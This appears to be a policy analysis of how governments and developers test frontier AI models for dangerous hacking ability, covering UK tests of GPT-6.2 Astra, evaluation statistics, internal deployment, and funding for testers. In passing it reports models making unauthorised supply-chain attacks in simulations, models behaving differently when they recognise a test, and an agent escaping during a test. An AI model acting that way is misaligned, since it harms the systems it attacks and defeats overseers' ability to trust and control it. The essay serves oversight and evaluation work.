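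OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", so the British test did not reveal a danger that the company had missed. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The British result supports the rating on the second ground, but the test did not cover the first.

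Even so, officials learned things from the test that they could not have learned from OpenAI's rating. The test used a network that nobody had used before, so OpenAI could hardly have tuned the models to it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, showed how quickly the ability had appeared. Officials could also ask questions that a company might not choose to ask. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations run before its release, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

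The testers had little time to influence the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. They worked on a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If they had found something OpenAI had missed, the company would have had four days to respond. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader help with security work. The British result may not have prompted these measures, since the company's own rating was reason enough.

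There is no public case of a government test contradicting a developer's claim that a model was safe. Such a test would be the most valuable kind of check, because a company has more reason to understate its product's danger to a regulator than to exaggerate it.

### Why a company's own results can mislead

A developer chooses which dangers to test, how many attempts to make and which score counts as alarming. Anthropic's 0.80 mark for virology tasks and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold are both attempts to define danger in advance. Even if the developer makes these choices honestly, an official who sees only the results learns nothing about risks the company did not think of, and may not know how close the model came to a different threshold.

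The difficulty labels on a test can mislead. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on "Easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" ones and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels did not match how difficult the challenges were for that model. An official who received only a summary stating that the new model more than doubled the older one's success rate on hard challenges would miss the much larger rise on easy ones, which may matter more to a small firm with poor security.

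Testers can also make too little effort to draw out what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but the UK AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A developer close to a launch has little incentive to keep trying after the first reassuring result, while an attacker has a strong incentive to continue and can share whatever finally works. The UK AISI's February forecast similarly assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, but an attacker with a bigger budget would have no reason to stop there.

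Many companies have reported very little about their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 found that only three of seven leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but anyone can check the documents behind its count. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index covers much more than safety tests, and the researchers changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. Both studies predate SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers, which have probably improved reporting by the largest developers.

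Disclosure solves only part of the problem, because some of the necessary methods do not exist. Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists methods for evaluating severe risks as missing, along with measures of loss of control and of AI's ability to improve itself. A law can require a company to report on these subjects next year, but the company may have to develop the tests itself before it can run them.

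Officials also struggle to compare companies. The UK AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so its results don't show whether Anthropic's or Google's models are better or worse at the same attack. If one company reports a rating of "Critical" and another reports a virology score of 0.81, an official cannot rank them. This matters most for decisions like the one on GPT-5.6, because a company that has to wait will reasonably ask whether its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

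Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What twenty failed attempts prove

Suppose a developer tries 20 times to get a model to complete an attack, fails every time and reports that the model cannot do it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest success rate that would still produce this record at least 5% of the time is

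p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

At 95% confidence, the model could still succeed in up to about 14% of attempts. At that upper rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be enough.

When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the possible success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. A hundred failures leave a limit of about 3%, and it takes 299 to reach 1%. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. A company that reports 20 attempts at an automated test should therefore explain why it stopped. Stopping early is easier to justify when each attempt takes a week of a virologist's time.

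The same arithmetic makes the British result look strong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78,

or 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove less. If it also had 12 attempts, a true success rate of up to 22% would be consistent with the result. The difference between the two models is still far too large to be due to chance.

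These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and well designed. If the testers use the same poor instructions 299 times, the model may fail every time, yet an attacker with better instructions could succeed on the first attempt. Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty due to chance but doesn't make up for poor instructions. An official therefore needs to know what the testers tried as well as how often they tried it.

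Officials should also check whether a score measures a model's average success rate across attempts or whether it succeeded at least once. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges "at least once". A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Two companies could therefore report very different scores for equally capable models by choosing different measures.

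### Models that only employees use

Pre-release tests do not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff, and the summaries that California's SB 53 requires do not give officials access to the models.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Their letter also demanded mandatory independent audits and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The case for examining models before internal deployment is strong, because a model with access to the company's code, computing clusters and other models could do serious damage even if no customer ever used it. The escape of OpenAI's agent during a test shows that losing control before release is a practical problem.

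The timing of the examination is harder to settle. A release has a date, but employees may start using a new snapshot every few days, and a government test of each one would nearly halt research. A better trigger would be a company's decision to give a model to most of its staff or let it work on important systems without close supervision. Anthropic has already made such a decision separately, holding a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. An agency could ask for the evidence from that review without having to approve the model.

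### How much of the research AI does

Test results for a finished model also don't show how the company made it. If AI systems do much of a developer's research, its next model may arrive sooner and improve more than an official would predict from the models already on sale. The official would also want to know whether people still check the AI systems' work.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to require firms to tell the federal government what part AI plays in developing new models. The group published the plan while the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, was working out the government's relationship with developers.

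Americans for Responsible Innovation described a reporting mechanism in August. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), each covered developer would send the government a confidential report every quarter on the automation of its own research, and another whenever something material changed. The government would publish a combined report once a year, according to the group's website. It could also direct accredited private assessors to examine a company for cause. The mechanism is meant to keep officials from writing safety standards for last year's models while companies' internal research moves ahead.

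The duty to report material changes would fix a weakness in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have let companies wait until the next quarterly notice to report an important development. But "material" needs a definition. Otherwise, a company could decide that a system that now designs most of its experiments is just a better version of last quarter's system, and so not report it.

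A single percentage would also tell officials little. Suppose AI does 80% of a project's work ten times as fast as people, and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The project finishes

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times as fast.

If AI's share rises to 95%, the figure is about 6.9. An increase of 15 percentage points nearly doubles the speed because the work left to people limits how fast the project can go. A company that reports that AI writes 95% of its code might still move slowly if people have to choose and check every experiment. The filings would be much more useful if companies described which tasks still depend on people and how long those tasks take.

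Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a blog post from August, distinguishes between what AI can do on particular research tasks, how far each company has automated its own work, and how the company manages risks and any incidents. It also proposes openness about general scientific progress and about the documents that set out how a model should behave. Information about scientific progress could be made public without much harm. A company's progress towards automation is more sensitive because a rival could learn from it where to invest, so a confidential filing is a more realistic way for a government to get that information.

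A confidential filing is useful only if someone in government can tell whether it is accurate. Outsiders would find even the combined annual report hard to check, and because it would cover only a few developers, a detailed version might reveal which company was ahead.

### Money, testers and outside assessors

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Assuming each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 33. If CAISI spent it all on two evaluations a month, it would have a little over $400,000 for each.

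That is plenty to cover the computing time for a test such as Zero Energy. At median costs, the 23 successful British runs used less than $7,000 worth of model use. The expensive part was the five months of skilled work on the network. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles while a team builds such a test. An agency that can afford only one such project at a time will often find its newest test already too easy. This happened even to the much better-funded UK AISI, which had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time.

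The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has more experience than its budget alone would suggest. It says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, in biology and chemistry as well as hacking. CAISI counted a similar number, more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but these counts do not show how thorough each evaluation was. The configuration error in Zero Energy shows that a well-funded institute can still make mistakes. Outsiders know about that error because AISI published its methods, but they cannot check CAISI's recent work for similar ones.

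More money for CAISI has support in Congress and the industry. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre. But an authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and even with a tenfold increase, CAISI would need time to build up a staff of experienced testers, whom the developers also want to hire.

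Experienced testers could also come from the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. It suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. All have worked on AI and computer security, and their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them financially independent of developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services.

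The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but thinks this would be manageable because the research centres already work under Pentagon contracts. Time is the bigger problem, because the order allows at most 30 days, and the British had four days for GPT-6.2 Astra. The centres could use that time well only if they had built and checked their tests before the model arrived. They would be most useful building tests that CAISI and the NSA could run quickly, and reviewing the results afterwards.

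Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely more on private assessors. Developers would at first choose from an accredited list, and in the final phase the government would assign one assessor to each area of risk. Government assignment is much better, because a company that picks and pays its own assessor can avoid strict ones. But as Khan's commentary points out, certified assessors for these risks do not yet exist. Until they do, developers required by law to get an independent assessment would have to use the few firms that already do this work, some of which depend on the same developers for access and income.
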